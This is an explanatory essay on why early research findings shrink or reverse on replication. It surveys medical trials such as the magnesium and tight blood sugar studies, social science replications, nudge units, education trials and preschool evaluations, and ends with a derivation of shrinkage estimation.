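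Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), that replicability had not been the project's original outcome. The team had planned to test whether investigating an effect makes it decline. The results did not support that hypothesis, and most of them appeared only in the supplement to the project's paper. The team also stated in the paper that it had preregistered all its analyses, but the analysis behind the title was not in any plan. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, searched the project's files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis of replicability. The paper's measure of replicability was also generous, because it counted laboratories' repetitions of their own findings.

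The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its *Retraction Note* lists misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, outcomes chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. All the authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about preregistration were incorrect, but they disputed the other criticisms. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript, and the authors posted plans for one.

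Hullman, who had by then reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, thought retraction was clearly right. She said the paper was inconsistent about whether its "original discoveries" came from the pilots or the later confirmatory studies, and she could find preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots. This matters because a team that carries forward only its most reliable pilot findings will get a high replication rate whatever methods it uses afterwards.

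Switching outcomes is a form of flexible analysis, and here it happened in a paper that recommended preregistration as a safeguard. The null result for the original hypothesis is still of some use. On the conventional view, effects studied with large samples and full reporting should hardly decline, because these methods leave little room for selection. But the project had no comparison group of studies that used ordinary methods, so it could not show how much the careful methods helped.

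### Are declines more common than increases?

Protzko suspects that declines seem more common than they are because people are more likely to notice them. In his view, a steady effect is dull and a growing one only confirms the discovery, but a decline is as intriguing as a murder mystery. Some effects do grow. For example, chemotherapy for one common type of lung cancer became more effective over the years. Many research topics show no trend.

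Pietschnig and colleagues concluded that effects in intelligence research shrink about twice as often as they grow, and by more. They compared the first published study with the pooled result for 36 effects from 22 meta-analyses. Measured as correlations, the average difference was 0.18 for the 20 effects that shrank, 0.08 for the 10 that grew and 0.26 for the 6 that changed sign.

That ratio leaves out the six sign changes, and the answer depends on how one counts them. Someone who believed each first study, including its direction, would have been disappointed in 26 of the 36 cases. But if the pooled result is roughly right, a first study with the wrong sign was too low. Counted that way, 20 first studies were too high and 16 too low, which is about what chance would produce. Averaging the reported differences in the same way leaves a net overestimate of only about 0.04.

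Noise in small first studies could therefore explain most of the pattern, even if there was little publication bias. Pietschnig and colleagues also regard low power as the main cause, although they think researchers' incentives contribute. The first studies had an average power of 66% for effects that later grew, 49% for those that shrank and 16% for those that changed sign. Eight tests for bias found no meaningful difference between the effects that shrank and those that grew.

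Ecology and evolutionary biology provide stronger evidence of a general tendency to decline. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* examined trends over time in 87 meta-analyses from these fields. Effects declined in 67 of them, while about 44 would be expected to by chance. However, only 13 of those declines were individually statistically significant, and the average decline was small.

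## What later trials found about medical treatments

Medicine is a good field for checking early results because researchers sometimes follow a small trial with one that has ten or a hundred times as many patients. Most treatments never get such a test. For those that do, later research has confirmed many early findings, weakened many others and occasionally found harm.

### The most cited studies

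Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, collected the 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 with more than 1,000 citations each. Of these, 45 concluded that the treatment worked. He then looked for other research on the same questions that was of similar or larger size, or better designed. He did the same for 49 less-cited studies from the same journals and years, 38 of which reported a benefit.

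| What other research found | Highly cited studies | Less-cited studies |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment did not work | 7 | 2 |
| It worked, but much less well | 7 | 8 |
| It worked about as well | 20 | 20 |
| No adequate research to compare | 11 | 8 |

"Much less well" means that the reduction in risk was at most half the original, or that the benefit turned out to be short-lived or limited to fewer patients.

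Almost a third of the famous claims failed or shrank this much. Excluding the 11 that nobody had properly retested raises the share to 41%. The corresponding share for the less-cited studies is 33%, so the problem also affects less famous findings, though there are too few studies for a precise comparison.

Five of the six highly cited studies without random assignment reported effects that later failed to replicate or turned out to be smaller, compared with 9 of the 39 randomized trials. Those nine trials were also smaller, with a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the other 30.

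Hormone therapy accounts for two of the seven contradicted studies and is the only treatment among them for which later research found the opposite effect. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, those who took hormones after menopause had 44% less coronary disease than those who did not. But the women chose whether to take hormones, and those who did may have been healthier in other ways. When the Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to take hormones or not, hormones raised the risk of coronary events by 29%.

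For the other contradicted findings, later trials found no statistically significant effect. For example, a trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from one type of sepsis. In a later trial of 2,199 patients, deaths were 11% higher with the antibody, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two of the seven studies had measured a surrogate marker, a laboratory or bedside measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about. One, a study of nine patients with failing lungs, found that inhaled nitric oxide improved their blood oxygen, but five later trials with 535 patients found no clinical benefit. The other, a hormone trial, found better cholesterol and clotting measurements. Later research challenged only the inference that these improvements would mean less heart disease, and inferences from surrogate markers can be wrong even when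 neither luck nor selection has inflated the measurements.

### Dramatic first results

Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, tested whether dramatic early results are large enough to remain meaningful despite some exaggeration. They searched the Cochrane database for significant odds ratios of 5 or more. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who don't. Among 85,002 comparisons, 8,239 had such a result in the first published trial. Those trials were typically tiny, with a median of 18 events.

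The team examined a random sample of 250 of these topics. Pooling the first trial with later ones reduced the effect in 90% of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. If 20% of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means 75% of treated patients do, while 4.20 means 51% do. The typical treatment therefore still looked useful, but the real shrinkage was probably larger, because the pooled figure includes the large effect from the first trial.

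Very large effects that appeared only in a later trial shrank even more after pooling, from a median of 10.02 to 2.60. This is unsurprising, since the pooled figure includes at least one earlier trial that found a smaller effect. Of 500 topics with a very large effect in either a first or a later trial, 46 kept a very large and highly significant effect after pooling, and none of those concerned deaths. The only treatment in the whole database with a large, well-supported effect on mortality was oxygenating the blood outside the body for newborns with severe respiratory failure.

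In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues found only 44 very large effects that had later been tested in a trial with at least 200 events. The original trials had a median of 99 patients. The effect was smaller in the large trial in 43 of the 44 cases, and in 19 the large trial found no significant effect in the same direction.

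The first trial's P-value was a better guide than its effect size. When the P-value was below 0.001, the large trial confirmed a benefit or harm in 19 of 21 cases. It did so in only 6 of the other 23 cases, even though the effects in those first trials had also looked very large. This fits van Zwet and colleagues' estimate that results with such low P-values nearly always have the right direction.

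The size of a treatment's published effect can be a poor guide to whether the treatment works, as early HIV research shows. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes 25 randomized trials that reported significantly improved survival before truly potent drugs existed. Some of the treatments were later approved, some remained controversial and others failed, but their published effects had all been about the same size.

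Pooling several trials reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Pereira and Ioannidis (2011) took pooled results that were significant in 2005 and added the next five years of data. The median effect shrank to 85% of its earlier size, and to 67% where there was less data in 2005.

### Very large trials and smaller ones

Another way to check early results is to compare all the small trials of a treatment with the large ones, regardless of their results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 participants each, mostly on heart disease, with smaller trials of the same treatments. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 large trials of COVID-19 treatments (median 1,374 patients) with 175 small ones (median 126).

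Both teams used a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio from the small trials divided by the one from the large trials. When the outcome is bad, such as death, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the treatment looked better in the small trials. A ratio of 1 means the small and large trials agree, and a ratio of 0.85 means the small trials' odds ratio was 15% lower. If 20 in 100 patients die with or without a drug, small trials with this bias would show 17 or 18 deaths per 100 among patients who took it.

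| Odds ratio in small trials ÷ odds ratio in large trials (95% confidence interval) | Trials over 10,000, mostly heart disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| All small trials | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.03) | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) |
| Only small trials published up to the year of the first large one | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.95) |

(Kastrati and colleagues divided the other way round and reported 1.05 for the earlier trials. The table inverts their figures to match.)

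In the 2024 comparison, smaller trials agreed with the very large ones on average, but the early ones were slightly too favourable. The overall agreement is partly because some of the "smaller" trials were themselves large, with more than 9,000 participants. In the COVID-19 comparison, the smaller trials were actually small, and the gap for the early trials was nearly four times as wide.

The significance filter alone can't explain these gaps, because it inflates a pooled result only if trials without significant results are missing. In the COVID-19 data, only 15 of the 175 small trials had significant results, so journals had published many that did not. Kim and colleagues found more problems with missing data and outcome measurement in the small trials. Unpublished trials may also have contributed.

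Selection can still affect which treatments are tested in very large trials. Few organizations will pay for a trial of 10,000 people unless earlier trials looked promising, so the earlier trials of these treatments have been selected for favourable results. Small trials that start after the large one are not selected in this way, and in both comparisons their results were less favourable than those of the early trials. Kastrati and colleagues suggest that this difference may also arise because a very large trial is so influential that later investigators' results come to agree with it.

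For COVID-19, the gap between small and large trials varied by treatment. Plasma from recovered patients appeared to reduce deaths by 22% in 29 small trials, but by only 1% in nine large ones. Colchicine, a gout drug, also appeared to reduce deaths by 22% in small trials and had no effect in large ones. Corticosteroids reduced deaths by about a tenth in both, so in small trials they looked less effective than plasma and colchicine, which had little or no effect in large trials.

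The 0.85 is probably somewhat too extreme as a summary. It includes several comparisons of just one large and one small trial, and leaving these out gives 0.89. The analysis also counts the same antibody trials more than once, because it includes patients with antibodies of their own, patients without them, and then both groups together. For deaths alone, the figure is 0.90. Kim and colleagues had not registered the study in advance, and they decided case by case which trials counted as large.

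Kastrati and colleagues also counted how often very large trials succeed. Of 120 such trials, 41 had a significant result on the main outcome, and 33 of those favoured the new treatment. Only 18 found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes. However, a non-significant difference was not a failure for 17 of the 120, which set out to show only that a treatment was no worse than another, and at least 15 of those did so.

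### Magnesium after a heart attack

Magnesium is cheap, and in animals it limits damage to the heart muscle and makes dangerous rhythms less likely. By 1991 several hospitals had tried infusing it into patients with suspected heart attacks. *Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and colleagues, 1991) pooled seven small trials with 1,301 patients. Of the 657 patients given magnesium, 25 died (3.8%), compared with 53 of the 644 who did not receive it (8.2%). Magnesium seemed to prevent more than half of the deaths, but this estimate was based on only 78 deaths.

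A trial in Leicester, LIMIT-2, then tested the idea in 2,316 patients, and neither doctors nor patients knew who received magnesium. Deaths within 28 days were 24% lower with magnesium (confidence interval 1% to 43%, P = 0.04), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Second Leicester Magnesium Intervention Trial* (2010). The estimated reduction, based on about 200 deaths, was half the size of the earlier one and only just statistically significant.

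*Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (1994) reported that the advantage had lasted when the same patients were followed for an average of 2.7 years, with deaths from all causes 16% lower in the magnesium group. This was weaker confirmation than it seems, because if chance had put more of the frailest patients in the placebo group, longer follow-up would not correct that imbalance.

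The decisive trial was the Fourth International Study of Infarct Survival, reported in *ISIS-4* (1995), which covered 58,050 patients at 1,086 hospitals in 31 countries. Within five weeks, 2,216 of the 29,011 patients given magnesium had died (7.64%), compared with 2,103 of the 29,039 not given it (7.24%). The difference of 4 more deaths per thousand patients was not quite statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from no effect to a 12% increase in the odds of death, so it excluded even a small benefit.

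Supporters of magnesium had several explanations. The hospitals in ISIS-4 started treatment late, a median of eight hours after symptoms began. They usually gave magnesium after starting clot-dissolving drugs, whereas LIMIT-2 gave it before, when it might protect the heart from damage as the blood returned. The patients in ISIS-4 were also at fairly low risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

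ISIS-4 was large enough to test most of this.

| Patients in ISIS-4 | Died with magnesium | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entered within six hours of symptoms | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Received no clot-dissolving drug | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| No clot-dissolving drug, entered within 12 hours | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Highest-risk fifth of those entered within six hours | 20.0% | 18.3% |

The patients who received no clot-dissolving drug are the most relevant comparison for the early trials, because few people in those trials had received one either. Before the ISIS-4 results were known, the LIMIT-2 investigators had concluded that the benefit did not depend on clot-dissolving drugs or on how soon treatment began.

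But LIMIT-2 gave magnesium before the clot-dissolving drug, and these subgroups don't reproduce that order. The objection was serious enough for the US government to support another trial. *The Magnesium in Coronaries Study (MAGIC)* describes this trial, which gave magnesium early to high-risk patients. Among its 6,213 patients, 15.3% of those given magnesium died within 30 days, compared with 15.2% of those given placebo. Given that result, chance and selective publication of small trials are the most plausible explanations for most of the original benefit.

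ISIS-4 also tested captopril, a blood-pressure drug, and a nitrate, which widens blood vessels. Each patient had an even chance of receiving captopril and, separately, an even chance of receiving the nitrate. Captopril did prevent deaths, about 5 per thousand patients. This benefit was about a ninth of the one reported in the small magnesium trials, and only a trial with thousands of deaths could have detected it reliably. In small trials, nitrates had appeared to cut early deaths by as much as a third, but in ISIS-4 the reduction was 3% and not significant.

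### Tight control of blood sugar

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with the highest levels tend to do badly. Van den Berghe and colleagues, in Leuven, Belgium, reasoned that lowering it with insulin might save lives, but the decisive trial of blood sugar control in intensive care found more deaths with the treatment.

In a 2001 trial, researchers kept blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in 765 patients. The other 783 received insulin only if their level rose above 215. In hospital, 55 patients died under tight control and 85 under ordinary care. The researchers stopped the trial early because of the benefit, which makes an overestimate of it more likely. Most of the patients had just had heart surgery, and the staff could tell which group each patient was in.

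In the team's second trial, on medical patients, 37.3% of those under tight control and 40.0% of the others died in hospital, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial of 2009 included 6,104 patients. Within 90 days, 829 patients under tight blood sugar control had died, compared with 751 under a looser target, a difference of 26 deaths per thousand patients. Blood sugar fell to dangerous levels in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others, which could have caused some of the deaths.

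Several differences between the trials could explain why the first found a benefit and the last found harm. In Leuven, patients received large amounts of sugar through a drip from the first day, so insulin may have prevented harm from the feeding itself, whereas most patients in NICE-SUGAR were fed by tube into the gut. Ordinary care in NICE-SUGAR aimed to keep blood sugar below 180 mg/dL, so tight control had less high blood sugar to correct than in Leuven. Leuven also measured blood sugar with precise laboratory equipment, while many NICE-SUGAR hospitals used less accurate bedside meters, which make it easier to give too much insulin.

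The second Leuven trial is evidence that feeding and measurement are not the whole explanation, because the same team used much the same methods and still found no clear reduction in deaths. Surgical patients in NICE-SUGAR did no better under tight control than medical ones, and if anything worse, which is evidence against a benefit limited to surgical patients. These results don't rule out a benefit under the exact conditions of 2001, but doctors elsewhere had adopted the target without those conditions, so NICE-SUGAR was the more relevant trial for them.

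The evidence that tight control raises mortality is weaker than it looked in 2009, because Adigbli and colleagues later pooled 20 trials and got a null result. Their result is much stronger evidence against the benefit originally reported than it is for harm.

### Should the larger trial win?

A large trial has little random error, but it can be biased or test something different from the earlier studies. Kastrati and colleagues rated 14 of the 82 very large trials in their sample as having a high risk of bias. Ioannidis acknowledges that nobody can prove the later studies in his collection right, since they often differed from the originals in how ill the patients were or what other treatment the patients received.

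An early result and a later, smaller one can both be right if a treatment works better in some hospitals than in others. In one early trial, opening a blocked artery with a balloon straight after a heart attack reduced deaths and repeat attacks by 58% compared with a clot-dissolving drug. When other researchers pooled trials with more than 2,500 patients, they found a reduction of 30%, and the benefit seemed to occur mainly at specialized centres. A patient near one of those centres might reasonably put more weight on the early result than a patient near an ordinary hospital.

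Even so, when a small trial and a larger one conflict and nothing obvious explains the difference, we have good reason to favour the larger one. People notice a small trial because of its result, but they would have noticed ISIS-4 or NICE-SUGAR whatever it found, so selection affects the larger trials' results much less.

Reviews of early findings could also be biased if researchers chose findings because they had failed. This is a concern for lists of famous reversals, but less so for the comparisons here, because Ioannidis chose studies by their citations, and Kastrati and Kim chose treatments that had large trials, without regard to whether the early results had held up. Early results also often fail to hold up in ordinary drug development. Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, cite evidence that when a mid-sized "phase II"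 trial reports a significant benefit from a new drug, the larger "phase III" trials confirm it only 40% of the time.

Treatments that get very large trials are not typical. Doctors may consider it unethical to withhold a treatment that looks overwhelmingly effective, so it never gets another trial, while a treatment that looks hopeless doesn't get funded. Very large trials are concentrated on cases where experts are unsure, so we can't infer from a success rate of 33 in 120 how many treatments work in general. Most treatments have no large trial, so doctors have to decide how far to trust the small ones.

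## Replications of behavioural and social interventions

Few social programmes are tested in a trial as large as ISIS-4, but social scientists have recently repeated many published studies. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers, using new participants or independent data. The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields including economics, education, psychology and sociology. The project was part of the same programme as the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues, who kept the original data and varied the analysis. Reviewers approved each replication plan in advance, and the median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original.

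Counting each paper once, 49.3% of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, 40.4% found no significant effect, and 9.7% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance alone can't explain the 9.7%, because even if none of the original effects existed, only about 2.5% of replications would reach significance in the opposite direction. Some of the effects probably depend on the setting or on details of the method.

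The 99.6% figure overstates how decisive the replications were, because it assumes that the original estimates were right. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A replication with the median sample of 545 would miss a real correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time.

### How much the effects shrank

Tyner and colleagues express the fall as both a 58.1% reduction in the correlation and an 82.4% reduction in shared variance. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, and it measures the proportion of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. It is about 6% for a correlation of 0.25 and 1% for a correlation of 0.10. Squaring makes any shrinkage look larger. For example, halving a correlation cuts shared variance by three-quarters.

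For an intervention, the 58% is the more useful figure. If half the participants receive a programme, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a benefit of about 0.52 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.20. The benefit is then about 60% smaller, and someone deciding whether to pay for the programme would have no reason to square it.

Some of the fall in effect size was inevitable because the project repeated only positive claims. To check how much this mattered, the team recorded every result, significant or not, in a subsample of 200 papers. They found that 89.6% were significant, so the project's rule excluded only about one claim in ten. Even if all the excluded claims had estimated effects of zero, including them would have lowered the average original effect by only about 10%.

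Most of the selection had happened earlier, when researchers and journals decided what to report. The original studies had a median of 206 participants, and at that size a correlation below about 0.14 isn't significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the significant results from studies of that size will average about 0.18. On this rough calculation, the significance threshold alone would account for about half of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10, and the rest would have to come from flexible analysis or differences between the studies. Real literatures mix large effects with small and nonexistent ones, so the true share could be quite different.

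Effects that were larger in the original studies shrank more on replication. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when replicators collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing datasets. The winner's curse predicts this pattern, although the two groups also came from different fields. For example, most psychology replications used new data, while most sociology replications used existing datasets.

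### Thirteen measures of success

The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Five of these measures show why the range is so wide.

| What counts as success | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original and new data, pooled, show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
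| The new data don't rule out an effect that the original study had at least a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| The new data alone show a significant effect in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The new estimate lies within the original 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| The original estimate lies within the new 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

The first measure is lenient because half of the evidence is the original result, which was already positive. The last measure is harsh because it treats the original estimate as exact and counts a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original. Even if nothing had inflated the original estimates, studies of these median sizes would meet it only about 69% of the time, so the 28.6% should be compared with 69% rather than 100%.

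The first three measures mostly assess whether there is an effect at all, and the last two assess whether the original estimate was about right. Someone choosing between programmes needs to know the size of the effect, and on the last two measures the literature replicated considerably less well than the headline figure of "about half" suggests.

But many of the 274 claims have nothing to do with interventions. The project accepted any quantitative finding about people or organizations, including associations in survey data, so its 49.3% success rate is not specific to social programmes. Researchers started replications for 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, depending mainly on whether a team could do the work with the time and money available. Large field trials of programmes, which need more of both, are therefore probably underrepresented. Education had the highest success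 rate, 63%, but from only 13 papers, and the differences between fields were no larger than chance would produce.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any options or significantly changing what they stand to gain or lose. Typical nudges are simpler letters, reminders, and notes about what most other people do. Governments took up the idea quickly, and more than 200 official teams now work on it worldwide.

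In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every government trial that two nudge units had run in the United States since 2015. They compared 126 of these trials, covering more than 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% in the control groups. In the government trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, from 17.3%.

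The journal trials were much smaller, with a median treatment group of 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. The journal trials also showed signs of selection for statistical significance. In nine of the journal papers, the most significant nudge had an estimated effect between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold for significance, while in only two was it between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such drop below the threshold.

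DellaVigna and Linos fitted a model that allows for selective publication. They estimated that a trial with no significant result was only a tenth as likely to appear in a journal as a trial with at least one. Correcting for this lowers the journal average to 3.9 points, which removes 66% of the gap between the academic and government trials. When the model also accounted for the nudges' characteristics, selective publication explained 77% of the gap and those characteristics about 20%. Academic researchers more often met people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

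DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, but 26 papers are too few to estimate the share precisely. Their estimate is 66%, with a standard error of 26 percentage points. In their 2020 working paper, they had written that publication bias, made worse by low power, could account for the full difference.

Low power doesn't have a separate share, because small trials don't bias an average if all are published. The model can simulate what journals would have reported under other conditions, with the academic nudges' true effects held constant.

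| Simulated average effect in journals (percentage points) | Small trials, as in the journals | Large trials, as in government |
|---|---|---|
| With selective publication | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| With every trial published | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The top right figure is surprisingly high, since luck adds little to an estimate from 10,000 people. Most of the 2.5 points that selective publication still adds must therefore come from leaving out nudges that truly did little. A reader of such a literature would have an accurate idea of what each published nudge achieved but would expect too much from the next one. DellaVigna and Linos acknowledge that they can't measure how much the real journals favoured lucky results and how much they favoured nudges that worked better, because the government teams did not repeat the academic trials.

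Researchers seem to have overestimated the effects of nudges. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4.0 percentage points among academics and 1.95 among practitioners, who were more likely to have seen nudges fail.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points may still be worthwhile, since rewording a letter costs almost nothing. DellaVigna and Linos think this figure understates what behavioural science can do, partly because a team that tests several nudges can adopt the best one. Selecting the best performer introduces another winner's curse, but the resulting bias is small in trials this large.

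### Large education trials

Education offers a similar comparison, because two large funders publish every trial they commission: the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), whose programmes Simpson reordered, and the National Center for Education Evaluation, a US government body. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 141 of these trials, with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.04 when more precise trials were given more weight.

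Reviews of the wider literature usually put the typical effect between 0.25 and 0.50 standard deviations, and one synthesis of more than 800 meta-analyses put it at 0.40. For comparison, a year of teaching and growing up raises reading scores by about 0.23 standard deviations at around age 11. An effect of 0.06 is therefore about a quarter of a year's progress, which would be a good return on a cheap programme. An effect of 0.40 would be about a year and three-quarters of progress, which is hard to believe of the typical programme.

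Researchers who test their own materials can report even larger effects. *Experimental education research*, by Sims, Anders and colleagues, describes a trial in 54 mathematics classes in which some pupils practised one topic at a time and others mixed topics. A month later, those who had mixed topics scored 0.83 standard deviations higher on a test the researchers had written to cover exactly the material in the worksheets. This is good evidence that mixing topics helps pupils remember them, but the gain would very probably have been smaller on a broad mathematics exam.

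Selection probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.40. Unlike these two funders, the wider literature leaves out many disappointing results. The funders also chose programmes that looked promising, and applicants to the EEF had to supply evidence that theirs worked, so some regression to the mean was likely.

Defenders of the programmes can argue that schools carried them out badly. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis take this seriously, because a method that works in a few closely supervised classrooms has to be turned into something that hundreds of teachers can follow. The EEF's trials provide a partial test. Trials run under favourable conditions, with more involvement from the developers, had an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.01 under ordinary conditions. The difference supports the argument, but 0.05 is still far below 0.40.

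Some trials also show at which step a programme failed. Sims and colleagues discuss one in which pupils did finger and hand exercises for eight weeks. The exercises were meant to help them write faster, leaving more attention for what they were writing. Neither their speed nor the quality of their writing improved. Because the exercises failed at the first step, the breadth of the writing test can't explain the lack of improvement in quality.

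Another reply is that pupils in the comparison group are also being taught. Both funders compare a new programme with an active alternative, usually whatever the schools would otherwise have done. If that is already good teaching, an excellent programme may add very little, so 0.06 should not be read as the value of good teaching. But a school that is thinking of buying the programme faces the same comparison, so the small number is relevant to its decision.

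Effect sizes also vary with study design. Sims and colleagues report a median effect of 0.10 on broad tests and 0.17 on narrow ones. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite another comparison, in which randomized experiments averaged 0.16 and non-randomized ones 0.23. None of these differences is large enough to close the gap alone, though together they might close much of it. The figures come from different collections of studies, so they can't simply be added up.

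The average of 0.06 is also much better established than the effect of any one programme. The typical trial had less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated how strongly each trial favoured a real benefit over no effect, and found that 23% supported a benefit, 38% supported no effect, and 40% were inconclusive. Sims and colleagues extended the EEF series to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision. They recommend narrower tests, which would detect more effects but make programmes harder to compare.

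### From Perry Preschool to Tennessee

Researchers have tested preschool for poor children repeatedly since the 1960s, with increasingly disappointing results. The tests began with the Perry Preschool project in Michigan, a small, intensive programme for very disadvantaged Black children. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perry and a similar project, Abecedarian, improved children's later schoolwork and, in adulthood, their employment, income, health and criminal records. Hopes for the long-term benefits of public preschool rest largely on these two projects. But only 123 children took part in the Perry study, so its statistically significant estimates were probably too large, even if the programme worked well.

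The Head Start Impact Study tested the federal preschool programme for low-income families by randomly allocating places at centres with more applicants than they could take. Before kindergarten, the Head Start children had gained more than the control group in language and literacy, but not in mathematics. By the end of kindergarten, those advantages had disappeared.

Tennessee's state preschool programme then had negative longer-term effects. In 2009 and 2010, 79 oversubscribed sites offered places at random, and Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 of the applicants. At the end of the preschool year, the children who had attended scored higher on achievement tests than those who had not, but most of the differences were no longer significant a year later. By third grade, the attenders scored lower on state tests, with significant differences in mathematics and science, and the deficit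 was largest in sixth grade. By then they also had more disciplinary infractions, worse attendance and more placements in special education, although they were no more likely to repeat a year.

The winner's curse may have made Perry look better than it was, but it can't explain how a lead turned into a deficit within a single group of children. The early tests covered only the 1,076 children whose parents had consented to extra testing, but the later switch to the full group can't fully explain the reversal, because the smaller group's results also turned slightly negative in later years. Bad luck in the allocation is possible, though it is unlikely to have produced a large difference among almost 3,000 children. The scores were lower in every grade from third to sixth, which makes the deficit somewhat more credible, though the four measurements are not independent because they come from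 the same children.

Tennessee's programme was not obviously bad. It met nine of the ten standards that a national research institute recommended at the time, and its classrooms were at least as good as those in evaluations of other state programmes. However, it was much less intensive than Perry. It has also changed since. The news story *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the early findings contributed to a 2016 law that was meant to raise quality and requires districts to use research-based curricula.

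The comparison groups also had different alternatives to the programmes. Children in the Perry study's comparison group had few other sources of intellectual stimulation. In Tennessee, about a third of the non-attending children whose parents the researchers interviewed went to Head Start or a private centre, and 63% were cared for at home. In a lottery for preschool places in Boston, which Durkin and colleagues also describe, only about 3% of the children who lost went to no preschool, and by third grade there was no difference between winners and losers. Good alternatives can shrink a programme's measured benefit to nothing, but they can make it look harmful only if they are better than the programme, and the usual alternative in Tennessee was care at home.

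The benefits of preschool may also depend on later schooling. The 12% of Tennessee children who went on to better schools and had better teachers still benefited from preschool in third grade. This suggests that an early lead lasts if later teaching builds on it, but the result comes from one small subgroup and doesn't explain why the other children fell behind.

Some evidence suggests that the effect itself changed over the decades. One study compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986 and found that those who had attended Head Start did better as adults, even though their lead in test scores had faded. A later analysis followed the same families for longer and found smaller benefits, with mostly negative effects among children who had attended more recently. Parents decided which child attended, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. Findings on special education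 have shifted similarly. According to *Special Education Outcomes for Students Attending a State-Funded Pre-K Program* (2026), early studies found that public preschool reduced the need for special education, while recent studies of large programmes have had mixed results.

Much of the favourable evidence also comes from a method that can only measure the early lead. Many evaluations of state preschools compare children who were just old enough to attend with children who just missed the cut-off, when the older ones start kindergarten. Nearly all of them find benefits, including in Tennessee. But the younger children then attend preschool themselves, which ends the comparison. Even if all these estimates were accurate and free of selection, a government that relied on them would expect a lasting benefit that the studies had not measured.

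The harm in Tennessee may not last either. The most striking results from Perry and the earlier Head Start siblings came in adulthood, and the Tennessee sixth graders were only about 12. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) describes a grant to follow them through high school.

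## How far to discount an early result

When an early result has no large follow-up, the standard way to correct it is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards what is typical of similar cases. Noisier estimates are pulled more strongly. Shrinkage requires a prior, which is the distribution of values that seemed plausible before the estimate was made. Other corrections don't need a prior, but they require new data or leave a wider range of uncertainty.

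### The share that is real

Suppose the true effects of reading programmes follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a trial of one programme gives an estimate x with standard error s. A possible true effect μ is more plausible the closer it lies to both m and x. Its plausibility is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

exp(−(μ − m)² ÷ 2τ²) × exp(−(x − μ)² ÷ 2s²)

The product is itself a bell curve, with its peak where (μ − m) ÷ τ² equals (x − μ) ÷ s². Solving for μ gives the corrected value:

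corrected value = m + (x − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Across many such programmes, the estimates would have a variance of τ² + s², where τ² comes from real differences and s² from chance. The formula multiplies the estimate's distance from the mean by τ²/(τ² + s²), the share of the variance that comes from real differences.

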